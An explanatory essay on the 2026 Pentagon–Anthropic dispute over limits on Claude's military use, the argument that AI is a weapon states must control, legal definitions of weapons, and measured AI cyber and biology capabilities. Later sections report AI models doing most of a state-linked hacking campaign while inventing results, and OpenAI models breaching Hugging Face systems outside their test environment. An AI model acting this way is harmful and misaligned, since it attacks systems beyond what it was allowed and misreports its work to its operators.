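# Whether AI Should Be Treated as a Weapon, and Who May Own Strategic AI Capabilities

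## The 2026 dispute and the argument that came out of it

In early 2026, a contract dispute in the United States drew wide attention to the question of whether advanced artificial intelligence is a weapon and, if so, who may own it. The US Department of War (a secondary name that the Department of Defense has used since September 2025) wanted to use the AI model Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic, the San Francisco company that develops Claude, refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that fire without human involvement. The government responded by declaring the company a risk to national security. Commentators then argued more broadly that AI is becoming a weapon as important as the nuclear bomb, that only states may hold such weapons, and that private companies therefore may not keep the final say over AI.

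### What a developer sells and how it can limit its use

Claude is a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Its main American rivals come from OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's company xAI. A developer trains such a model by running a program that processes enormous quantities of text and adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model's responses are useful. The weights are stored as a very large file, and anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the model without the developer's cooperation.

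The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the lawsuit that followed the dispute, describes three ways Anthropic limits what customers do with the commercial version of Claude. Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions, which leads it to refuse some requests. Separate software monitors for harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene. Customers also agree to a usage policy, a contract that lists forbidden applications.

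Anthropic had much less control over Claude Gov, the version for national security customers. Its monitoring software could not intervene, and Anthropic could not see the results. Once a copy was running on the department's systems, the company could not read the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. To change Claude's behaviour, it would have had to train a replacement, which the department would test before accepting. The government did not dispute any of this in court. The usage restrictions on the military were written commitments that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing.

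### The negotiations up to 3 March 2026

US intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the department signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic's usage policy for military customers already prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, while those prohibitions were in force.

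The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's internal AI platform. The department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth made the demand general policy, ordering "any lawful use" language into all of the department's AI contracts within 180 days in a strategy memorandum from the Department of War (2026).

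Two incidents made the talks worse. In early December Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the ban on autonomous weapons would still hold if hypersonic missiles were flying towards the United States and Claude could stop them. Albergotti (2026), in *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, reports two versions of the reply. People familiar with the administration recall Amodei suggesting that the Pentagon check with Anthropic during the attack. Anthropic calls that "patently false" and says every draft it proposed allowed missile defence. Michael later told the court that Anthropic had wanted a real-time call before granting an exception. The court found no evidence that the company had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy.

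Michael objected to exceptions even when Anthropic was willing to grant them. SecurityWeek reported his complaints that each new case, such as a drone swarm, needed its own exception, and that he could not predict every military use of AI for the next 20 years. He said that was when the Pentagon began to insist on all lawful use.

The other incident followed the January raid in which US forces captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic asked Palantir, the data-analysis company through which the military mainly used Claude, whether the model had played a part in the raid. Anthropic describes the question as routine, but Palantir and the Pentagon took it as a possible threat to their access. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) quotes Michael's fear that the software might go down or refuse a request during the next such operation. The military did depend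 on Claude, which was then the only frontier model on the classified networks. The fear of a shutdown was weaker, because Anthropic could not switch off a deployed copy. Claude's training could still have led it to refuse a request, but the department could test for that itself.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called the company's concerns "understandable", and gave it until about 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, a formal finding that lets the department exclude a supplier from sensitive systems, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude.

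Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Department of War and others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced the designation in a post and forbade anyone doing business with the military to conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work that evening. The formal designation of 3 March was much narrower than Hegseth's post, excluding Anthropic from procurements involving national security systems. The district court held the formal designation unlawful in August.

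### The reasons each side gave

The government's case rested on who makes military policy. In Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it's 'not democratic' for Anthropic to limit military use* (2026), Michael argued that Congress passes laws, the president signs them and agencies write the regulations, so a company that adds its own rules on top is acting undemocratically. Wildeford, in *The Pentagon's War on Anthropic*, thought the department's tactics were terrible but still called this principle "entirely defensible". If every contractor could veto uses on moral grounds, corporate boards would shape military doctrine. The Pentagon also remembered that Google left Project Maven, a programme for analysing drone footage, in 2018 after its employees protested.

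In CBS News' *Pentagon official on Anthropic AI feud*, Michael added that Anthropic's exceptions were unnecessary because law and Pentagon policy already barred both uses. He had offered to acknowledge those rules in writing and to give the company a place on the military's AI ethics board. Beyond that, he said, "you have to trust your military to do the right thing". Anthropic replied that the new wording would let the department disregard the safeguards at will.

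On surveillance, the problem was the word "lawful". Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, pointed out that the government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Scattered records reveal little, but AI can assemble them into a picture of any person's life, for millions of people at once, and the law has not caught up. SecurityWeek reported Michael's complaint that Anthropic did not want the department to bulk-collect public information on people. The exception therefore covered conduct that the law might well allow, so an assurance that the military would obey the law could not settle the matter.

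Anthropic did not oppose autonomous weapons in principle. Amodei thought they might prove necessary, but judged current models too unreliable to run them and offered to work with the department on improving them. He also worried about oversight, because soldiers can refuse an order but a fleet of ten million drones under one person's command cannot. Michael's assurance on this point was weaker than it sounded, because the relevant directive, 3000.09, regulates autonomous weapons but does not forbid them. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains that the directive defines them as weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but a commander's decision to deploy the weapon can meet that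 requirement.

In CBS News' *Read the full transcript of our interview with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, Amodei said that Congress, rather than a company, should decide these questions in the long run. Until Congress acts, he argued, a private firm may choose what it sells, and a customer who dislikes the terms can buy elsewhere. When the interviewer objected that Boeing doesn't tell the military what to do with its aircraft, Amodei replied that generals understand aircraft well, while AI changes so fast that its developer is a better judge of what it can do reliably. Astral Codex Ten's *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic* argued that the Pentagon had every right to avoid contracts that restricted it, but that it had signed this one and other suppliers were available.

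### The argument in three premises

Within days of Hegseth's announcement, the technology analyst Ben Thompson moved the discussion from contracts to power in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*. About a week after the break, the economics writer Noah Smith published *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?* in Noahpinion. He was partly answering Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser who saw the designation as an attack on private property. Thompson and Smith both used Amodei's own views against him. In January, Amodei had said that selling advanced AI chips to China was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". Thompson asked what would follow from taking the analogy literally.

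Put together, their essays yield an argument with three premises:

1. **Frontier AI is, or soon will be, a weapon of nuclear importance.** Thompson states this conditionally: current models do not rival the US military, but Amodei himself has argued that AI is on that path. Smith is less guarded. Many people in the industry, he reports, expect AI to become more powerful than all nuclear weapons put together. He adds a nearer danger from AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, and imagines an angry teenager using one to obtain an engineered virus.

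2. **A state cannot tolerate an independent holder of such power.** For Thompson the danger is an "independent power structure" that seeks to escape US control. Smith appeals to the monopoly on force, the state's claim that violence within its territory is legitimate only when the state uses or permits it. A state that a private militia can defeat is no longer able to make laws, defend the country or carry out the will of its people.

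3. **The law already reserves such weapons to states.** This premise is Smith's. Americans can own a gun, he writes, but not a tank with a working main gun, and certainly not a nuclear bomb. Thompson does without it. His essay opens by dismissing international law as "fake", on the ground that no body exists with the power to enforce it.

### Three conclusions

People who accept these premises have drawn at least three conclusions, and they often slide from one to another.

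One view is that firms may not own the capability at all. Smith comes close to this when he equates a company's demand for full control of frontier AI with a right to possess nuclear weapons. Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, spoke of ownership directly. *Palantir CEO's rant about the Anthropic-Pentagon feud threatening his company* (Gioino, 2026) reports his warning that if Silicon Valley takes white-collar jobs and also fails the military, the state will nationalize companies or their assets. He thought the left and right would unite behind this. Karp had a stake in the dispute, because Palantir's military products relied on Claude and the designation threatened to remove it.

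A more modest conclusion is that the company should stay in private hands but have no power to restrict how the state uses its product. The negotiations were over that power. Thompson argues that the government can either get Anthropic to accept a subservient position and leave decisions about use to Congress and the president, or it can destroy the company or remove Amodei. He wants Anthropic to survive as an American champion, so his preferred outcome would not change who owns it.

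Palmer Luckey, founder of the weapons company Anduril, reached the same conclusion without relying on the nuclear comparison. He argued in *Palmer Luckey says Silicon Valley has the Pentagon all wrong* (Angelo, 2026) that decisions about military use should stay "in the hands of the people", and that a defence company that goes beyond what elected leaders require is asking for a "corporatocracy". He thinks simple-looking terms conceal questions of policy. If a contract allows autonomous systems only for defence, somebody still has to decide what counts as autonomous, and whether protecting a ship during an attack counts as defence. Luckey supported the blacklisting and, according to Axios' *Luckey says Pentagon could have been "more forceful" against Anthropic* (2026), would have gone further. He said the involvement of AI did not change the underlying calculation, and the same reasoning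 would apply to a radar or a rifle.

Wiblin (2026), in *Are Anthropic and its supporters hypocritical, naive, and anti-democratic?*, replied that Luckey had merged two ideas. In Wiblin's view, democracy requires that elected leaders decide on national security, but not that private people supply whatever the government wants, on the government's terms, "on pain of destruction".

The remaining conclusion is that the state should regulate the public's access to AI as it regulates access to weapons. Smith devotes the second half of his essay to it. He concedes that societies leave some deadly machines, above all cars, in general use because the economy depends on them, but he suspects that AI agents have escaped regulation mainly because nobody has yet committed an atrocity with one. Thompson agrees with Smith that Anthropic should be subordinate to the government, but disagrees about restricting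 the public's access. He favours openly available models because he thinks the best defence against AI will be more AI.

### Ownership, custody and control of use

In this debate, "control" can mean ownership, custody or control of use, and a missile shows the difference. Suppose a contractor builds a missile and sells it to the navy. The navy now has ownership, which is legal title. If the missile goes back to the factory for repair, the contractor has custody, which is physical possession, but the navy keeps title. Even then, the contractor does not have control of use, which is the power to decide what the missile is for and whether anyone fires it. Wildeford observes that Raytheon, for example, does not choose the Pentagon's targets.

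Ownership and control of Claude were divided differently. Anthropic kept title to the model and its own copy of the weights. Copies for classified work ran on government and contractor systems that Anthropic could not access. As Karp told Fortune (2026), "It's our stack that runs the LLMs" (large language models). The department controlled day-to-day use, subject to the two contractual prohibitions. In this respect, the Pentagon's position with Claude was more like its position with the missile than talk of a corporate veto suggests.

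An AI model differs from a missile in two ways. A missile's maker cannot keep a working copy after delivery, but an AI developer keeps the model and can sell its use to millions of other customers. Unlike a missile, a model may also refuse a task long after delivery because of choices the developer made in training.

### Forecasts and claims about what is right

Much of the argument consists of forecasts. Karp predicts nationalization. Thompson predicts that the United States would have reason to destroy a private company that built nuclear weapons and dictated terms to the military. Smith thinks no state can reasonably be expected to refrain from trying to seize control of frontier AI once it becomes a weapon of mass destruction. These forecasts could all prove accurate even if the conduct they describe is wrong. Wiblin accuses Thompson of moving from a forecast to a moral claim, and the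 wording supports him, since "it simply isn't tolerable" can mean either that the government will not put up with something or that it should not have to. The ambiguity also divided Thompson's readers. Gruber (2026) read the essay as a case against rule by corporations, while the journalist Nilay Patel read the same passage as a case for fascism.

Luckey's argument is openly about what is right, and so are parts of Thompson's, such as his objection that Amodei is unelected and unaccountable to the public. Smith's position mixes description with moral argument. His claim that a state needs a monopoly on force to function describes how states work, and it is a reason to obey the state only if what states do with that monopoly is worth protecting.

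Of the three premises, the one about nuclear importance is a forecast about technology, and the one about existing law is a factual claim that a lawyer could check. The premise that a state cannot tolerate a rival can be read as a prediction about how governments will behave or as a claim about what is right. "Firms may not" and "the state should" are claims about what is right, so they need a premise of the same kind. If the premise is only a prediction, it supports advising Anthropic to give way because it will lose. Smith's own advice to the company is close to this. He thinks it can only overthrow the nation-state or submit to its monopoly on force, and he recommends submitting.

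## What makes something a weapon in law

Smith's claim that the law already reserves weapons like AI to states depends on AI being a weapon in the legal sense, and no single legal definition settles whether it is. Treaties, military manuals, criminal statutes and export rules define weapons for different purposes, using varying combinations of four tests: what the maker designed a thing to do, what its holder intends to do with it, what somebody actually does with it, and what harm it can cause. These tests can give different answers for the same object. A kitchen knife is designed for preparing food and its owner may intend only to cook with it, but it can kill, and somebody may use it to commit murder.

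### The international duty to review new weapons

The main international rule is Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons* (Lawand, Coupland and Herby, 2006), written for the International Committee of the Red Cross, says the duty also covers off-the-shelf products and existing weapons whose function has changed. Reviewers may attach conditions to their approval. They need to consider only a weapon's "normal or expected use", because people can use almost any weapon unlawfully.

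More than 170 states have joined the protocol. The United States has not, but it set up its own reviews in 1974, three years before the protocol existed. *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) reports that the United States conducts these reviews as a matter of policy and denies that customary law, the unwritten rules that bind all states, requires them. The paper also cites an estimate that fewer than 20 countries are known to carry out such reviews.

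The protocol does not define any of the three terms. Lawyers generally take a weapon to be an instrument for carrying out attacks, which the protocol defines as acts of violence against an adversary, "whether in offence or in defence". An interceptor that shoots down missiles is therefore also a weapon. A method of warfare is a way of fighting, such as high-altitude bombing. It may involve no weapon, as when an army starves a population.

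Lawyers disagree about what counts as a "means" of warfare. Buchan includes equipment that is not itself a weapon but directly affects a force's ability to attack. *Classification of Cyber Capabilities and Operations as Weapons, Means, or Methods* (Biller and Schmitt, 2019) uses the term only for weapons and weapon systems. Software that recommends targets to a human officer is therefore a means of warfare on Buchan's reading, but may not be on the narrower one. US practice is closer to the narrower reading. The Pentagon reviews weapons and weapon systems, and a definition proposed by one of its working groups limits weapon systems to components that directly cause injury or damage.

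National definitions also differ in the tests they use. The US Air Force defines a weapon by what its maker designed it to do, and the US Army by its intended effect. Norway's definition covers anything "particularly suited for use in combat". The United Kingdom gives only a list of examples, from bayonets to nuclear weapons. A reference work from the Geneva Academy, a research institute for the law of war, accepts use alone as a test, so an object can become a weapon when an attacker uses it as one.

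Biller and Schmitt count an object as a weapon only if it was designed to cause harm. A soldier who hits an enemy with a rock causes the same injury as a soldier with a club, but only the club is a weapon, because somebody made it for hitting people. An ordinary truck filled with explosives is not a weapon system either, although the explosives are weapons. Without this requirement, they argue, the category would be too broad for anyone to apply its rules.

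### When code counts as a weapon

These definitions are hard to apply to software because it rarely touches what it harms. The most influential guidance is the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a non-binding text in which an international group of experts set out how existing law applies to cyber operations. According to CCDCOE's *Legal review of cyber weapons, means and methods of warfare*, a guide from a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia, the manual defines cyber weapons as cyber means of warfare "used, designed, or intended to be used" to injure or kill people or to damage or destroy objects.

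Under that wording, something is a weapon if it is designed, intended or used to cause the right kind of harm. The experts also counted a loss of function as damage if it is permanent or requires repair. A program that disables a power station can therefore be a weapon, but one that only copies the station's files is not. Many governments avoid the word altogether. The US Air Force uses the term "cyber capability", which includes any program meant to disrupt or manipulate an adversary's information. Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, notes that no definition of "cyber weapon" is accepted worldwide.

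Schmitt edited the manual, but he and Biller later argued that computer code is never a weapon. They surveyed the ways weapons do damage, from blunt force to germs, and concluded that the weapon itself always delivers the final harm. Code only gives instructions that another machine has to carry out. Stuxnet, a malicious program, wrecked centrifuges at Iran's Natanz nuclear plant by making the plant's own controllers spin them too fast. Biller and Schmitt compare this with an air traffic controller who causes a crash by giving a pilot a false altitude in bad weather. The controller is responsible, they argue, but the message is not a weapon. They would instead classify some cyber operations as methods of warfare.

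If Biller and Schmitt are right, no AI model could be a weapon by itself, however dangerous, because its output consists of text and instructions. Their distinction is hard to maintain, though, because they accept that chemical weapons are weapons, and a nerve agent kills by disrupting the signals the body uses to control its own muscles. They also acknowledge that most scholars who have considered the question disagree with them about code.

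### US criminal law and the export lists

American criminal law defines weapons of mass destruction broadly. Section 2332a of Title 18 of the U.S. Code covers any weapon designed or intended to kill or seriously injure with toxic chemicals, any weapon involving a biological agent or toxin, any weapon designed to release dangerous radiation, and any "destructive device". Another section defines destructive devices to include bombs, grenades, mines, rockets with more than four ounces of propellant, and most guns with a bore wider than half an inch. The definition of a weapon of mass destruction therefore includes a hand grenade but not a program that blacks out a city.

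The U.S. federal definition of a destructive device excludes anything "neither designed nor redesigned for use as a weapon". Capability matters elsewhere in federal weapons law, but usually alongside purpose. The definition of a firearm includes a weapon that someone could readily convert to fire a projectile. The U.S. Code also prohibits objects that can endanger life by releasing radiation, but only if someone designed or intended them to do so. The ban does not cover a hospital's radiotherapy machine, even though it could hurt people, because its purpose is medical treatment.

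Export law instead uses lists of controlled items, which sellers may need a licence to send abroad. The State Department keeps the US Munitions List of military goods and services, and the Commerce Department keeps the Commerce Control List, which consists largely of dual-use items (those with both civilian and military uses). Both lists include weapons and other items. The Munitions List covers heavy body armour, for example, while most ordinary rifles and pistols have been on the Commerce list since 2020. Officials list an item mainly because of its technical characteristics and military value, but Commerce can also require a licence because of who the buyer is or what the buyer plans to do.

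AI entered this system mainly through hardware. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced chips based on their processing power and the speed of the connections between them. In January 2025 the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion extended the controls to the weights of some models, but within four months a new administration announced that it would rescind the rule.

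### Computing power as a measure of danger

Both sets of controls used computing power as a proxy for danger. So did President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which set a threshold for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (individual calculations). *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) argues that this measures the wrong thing. Regulators like computing power because they can count it and because officials can inspect chips at ports and data centres. But harm also depends on data, algorithms and what the system is used for.

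Gupta and Reddie's best evidence comes from small military systems. Ukraine's forces use models with millions of adjustable numbers, roughly a thousandth as many as the smallest large language models, on hardware about one-fourteenth as powerful as Nvidia's H200 chip. A dataset of Chinese origin called *Zhousidun* is used to train software that finds radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers. Neither use requires a frontier model. Chinese companies have also trained leading models, including DeepSeek-R1, on chips that complied with the export limits. Gupta and Reddie accept that computing power is relevant. These cases show that a computing-power threshold misses dangerous systems below it, though it could still help against dangers that only the largest models pose.

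They also think the measure is politically fragile. Nobody had specified which harm the controls were meant to prevent, so the argument shifted easily from security to trade. In December 2025 the Trump administration allowed sales of H200-class chips to approved Chinese customers in return for a share of the revenue.

Gupta and Reddie propose defining AI weaponization as the intentional use of an AI system to cause harm, or the system's "objective immediate capability" to do so. The harm may be physical, digital or psychological. A system also qualifies if it creates an asymmetric advantage in conflict, such as by enabling a small force to neutralize a larger one, or if it "materially" helps someone achieve any of these effects. The capability must be available immediately or after cheap modifications, so a model that monitors crops is not a weapon just because engineers could rebuild it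 to find tanks.

To apply the definition, regulators would test what a system can do. For chemical weapons, examiners would test whether a model can invent a new poison or plan a workable way of making it. Being able to explain what a nerve agent is would not count against the model. Gupta and Reddie note that the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a well-known benchmark of hazardous knowledge, does not measure this practical competence.

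Because of the "or" in Gupta and Reddie's definition, a system that can find and exploit unknown software flaws would count as a weaponized capability whatever its developer intended, and leading general-purpose models can now do this. Yet they also write that a model becomes a weapon through intentional development, modification or deployment for military effect, which is much narrower. They present their approach as the one humanitarian law already takes, which is only partly true. The law does regulate weapons by their effects, but most of the national definitions that Biller and Schmitt collected also require a harmful design or intention.

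### Hard cases

The airliners that hijackers flew into buildings on 11 September 2001 were weapons by intention, use and effect, but not by design. American prosecutors charged Zacarias Moussaoui, an al-Qaeda member arrested before the attacks, with conspiring to use weapons of mass destruction. Dawn's *Weak case against Moussaoui* objected that the law excludes devices not designed as weapons, which "sounds a lot like an aeroplane". The Los Angeles Times' *‘Weapons of Mass Destruction’ Defined for Moussaoui Jury* reported that when jurors asked for a definition, the judge told them that in this case the phrase meant turning aircraft into "missiles, bombs or similar devices". Moussaoui had already pleaded guilty and the jury was deciding his punishment, so it did not have to resolve Dawn's objection. Even on the prosecution's theory, it was the plot that turned the aircraft into weapons,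 so Boeing had not manufactured weapons of mass destruction and the airlines had not unlawfully owned them.

The US government once listed encryption as a munition, although encryption injures nobody. Until late 1996 the Munitions List included most software capable of keeping messages secret, because secrecy has obvious military value. Federal prosecutors investigated the programmer Philip Zimmermann for three years after PGP, his free encryption program, spread abroad, and dropped the case in 1996. The State Department let a cryptography textbook leave the country freely but classed a disk containing the book's source code as a munition. That distinction contributed to later court cases over whether code is speech. President Bill Clinton then moved commercial encryption to the Commerce list, although the underlying mathematics had not changed. Officials could in principle put model weights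 on the Munitions List without first showing that the weights meet any ordinary definition of a weapon. But the encryption precedent would give little support to a ban on private ownership, because Americans could lawfully own and use strong encryption within the United States throughout the years when they needed a licence to export it.

A general model that answers questions fails the design test because its developer trained it to respond usefully on almost any subject. If a user follows its instructions to make a nerve agent, the chemical is the weapon, and the model's role resembles that of a textbook or an expert adviser. Gupta and Reddie would still count the model as a weapon if its help greatly reduced the skill or time required. An army that buys the same model to draft reports does not need to review it as a weapon. Buchan does not count AI systems as weapons even when they map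 the battlefield or help military aircraft navigate.

The model's status changes when an army builds it into a targeting system, even if its weights stay the same. During the war in Gaza that began in 2023, Israel used one AI system, Lavender, to mark suspected militants as possible targets and another, Gospel, to identify buildings and other structures. Buchan classifies both as means of warfare because they inform targeting, although people make the final decisions. He treats Iron Dome, Israel's missile defence, as a single weapon system because it identifies and engages incoming projectiles in one uninterrupted process. If Claude were used to stop hypersonic missiles in the way Michael imagined, the Pentagon would make it part of a weapon system of this kind by connecting it to interceptors. A system like Lavender, which only recommends targets, could avoid an American weapons review.

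An AI agent instructed to disable an enemy's power grid meets the Tallinn definition because of its intended use. The agent is a model together with its instructions, tool access and target, and the same model may be doing ordinary office work for another customer at the same time. If the operator intends the agent only to steal documents, it falls outside the definition. Some governments would go further than the Tallinn experts and treat deleting data as an attack. Biller and Schmitt would call the operation a method of warfare but would not call the agent a weapon. Buchan adds that software that passively protects a state's own networks needs a new review if engineers modify it to pursue attackers into the attackers' networks.

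A missile in a warehouse is a weapon even though it harms no one there, and code can also count as one when nobody is running it. Most of the Tallinn experts thought that the rule against moving munitions through a neutral country applies to malware on a memory stick. By the same reasoning, the stored weights of a model trained specifically to guide munitions could count as part of a weapon system. The weights of a general-purpose model were not designed for that purpose. Whether they have "immediate" capability in Gupta and Reddie's sense depends partly on who holds them, because a frontier model needs expensive computers to run. A state with a data centre could quickly start using a stolen copy, but a person with only a laptop could not.

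Some AI systems are therefore already weapons or parts of weapons in law. They include air defences that select and engage targets, drones whose software guides them to a target, and, on the Tallinn view, agents built or directed to destroy computer systems. Software that recommends targets is a means of warfare on Buchan's reading. A general-purpose model is not a weapon or a means of warfare merely because it could perform the same functions. Its developer has not chosen a harmful function for it, and most of its customers never give it one. The legal classification applies instead to the system somebody builds around the model or to how somebody uses it.

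### Whether effects should count for more than design

Smith would find this answer too reassuring. In Noahpinion, he calls AI agents weapons because of what they can do, regardless of what their makers intended. He points out that software could crash cars, turn industrial robots against people or send military units false reports of an attack. He also credits a reader with the example of radio-controlled aircraft, which began as a hobby and whose descendants now destroy oil refineries and radar installations. This example is a problem for a legal test based on design, because such a test may apply only after the danger has appeared.

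Existing law gives this argument some support. The Chemical Weapons Convention defines a toxic chemical as any chemical that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm through its chemical action, regardless of why it was first made. The Biological Weapons Convention applies to germs and toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. Chlorine is comparable to a general-purpose model because it is used to purify drinking water but was also used to kill soldiers in the First World War.

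These treaties consider purpose as well as effects. Both allow peaceful uses, which is why a waterworks can keep tonnes of chlorine without possessing a chemical weapon. An AI law that followed this pattern would start with dangerous capabilities and then exempt legitimate uses, including most of what people do with frontier models. Without that exemption, the definition would also cover cars, airliners and much of the chemical industry. Biller and Schmitt persuasively warn against such excessive breadth.

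Smith's argument is strongest on scale. A tool that could kill a million people may need control, even though it would be absurd to call every rock a weapon. If a model would let almost anyone cause mass death, its developer's peaceful intentions would be little comfort. How close current models come to that is an empirical question. A government could restrict such a model without calling it a weapon. Governments already license mining explosives and control access to dangerous pathogens in laboratories because both can do great harm if misused.

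Classifying the model as a weapon would not determine who may own it either. Article 36 governs what states must do before they adopt a weapon and does not prohibit a company from making or possessing one. Arms manufacturers own missiles until they deliver them. Smith's conclusion about private ownership requires a rule that reserves this kind of weapon to the state.

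## How far AI compares with nuclear arms

Smith's claim about existing law would matter less if AI were as dangerous as a nuclear bomb, because legislatures could then write the missing rule. The comparison predates the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI have cited the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, as a model for governing AI. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) describes these proposals and argues against them.

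The comparison combines four claims about nuclear arms. One bomb can destroy a city. A country with a few bombs is dangerous to invade. The only country with bombs might dominate its rivals. And governments can restrict who gets them, because every bomb needs plutonium or enriched uranium. AI could resemble nuclear arms in some of these respects and differ in others. Thompson and Smith rely on different respects, since Thompson's "independent power structure" would need a decisive advantage over everyone else, while Smith's angry teenager needs only destructive power that has spread beyond anyone's control.

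### Attacks on computer networks

The best-known attack carried out mainly by AI is an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used the company's coding agent against about 30 organizations in technology, finance, chemicals and government. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, while people stepped in at a few decision points. Only a small number of the intrusions succeeded. The model also exaggerated its findings and invented some results, so the operators had to check its work.

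Government testers have since measured how far models get without human help. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for a model to break into. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a corporate network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (May 2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts. The model was also the first to complete an attack on a simulated industrial control system, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The industrial test is more relevant to physical destruction, because control systems run machinery.

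AISI also tracks the length of the cyber tasks that models can finish reliably, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend.

AISI spent five months building a harder cybersecurity range, Zero Energy, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. On 1 December, AISI announced that two had. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.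 GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took about 15 hours and cost $168.

According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), a real attack would have been harder because AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no security staff were watching the network, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organization. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks by themselves.

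In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken into the production systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, though no one had intended them to. It said the models were running with reduced safeguards in a test environment it had believed was isolated. Woodward and Rogoyski object to press reports that the models had "gone rogue" and blame OpenAI for failing to contain the test.

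The damage from real attacks has so far been modest by military standards. The NCSC has reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, but IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* reports its finding that they exploited familiar weaknesses and gave attackers no abilities that ordinary criminals lacked. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent. In late November an attack disrupted online services at the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays British pensions and benefits. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that AI tools appeared to have enabled it, although the investigation was not finished. The Korea Times' *UK's biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by cyberattack* (2026) reported that payments continued as normal.

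The NCSC thinks it highly likely that AI-powered malware will be used in a ransomware attack on critical British infrastructure by 2028. A long failure of power, water or hospital systems could kill many people, and cheap automation would let an attacker attack many of these systems at once. But getting into a network is only one step towards causing such a failure, engineers can often restore a damaged system, and no known cyberattack so far has done damage comparable to the destruction of a city.

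### Help with biological weapons

Biology offers a more direct route to killing on a nuclear scale, because a contagious pathogen keeps spreading after the attacker releases it. RAND (2026), an American research organization, judges that AI is lowering the barriers that have kept biological attacks out of reach for most people, but says it does not know how fast the capability will advance.

AI models do very well on written tests. The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about solving laboratory problems. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, leading experts averaged 22% on the portions they took, novices using AI scored 28%, and recent models working alone scored between 55% and 61%. The novices' score comes from *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), in which only ten people, all from non-scientific fields, took the written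 and multiple-choice tests. They scored much lower than models working alone, so they evidently failed to get the right answers from the models or to recognize them. By April 2026, SecureBio, the non-profit that developed the test, had found that GPT-5.5 exceeded every human expert's score on its question-and-answer evaluations.

AISI has also tested how much models help with practical work. In a December 2025 report, covered in Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, AISI found that non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely as those with only the internet to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus, and that novices could succeed at difficult laboratory tasks with a model's help.

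The largest public trial of actual laboratory work had less alarming results. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to attempt tasks that together modelled the production of a virus. All had internet access, and a randomly chosen half could also use the frontier models of summer 2025, without the usual safety filters. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence of tasks, as did five of the 76 without it.

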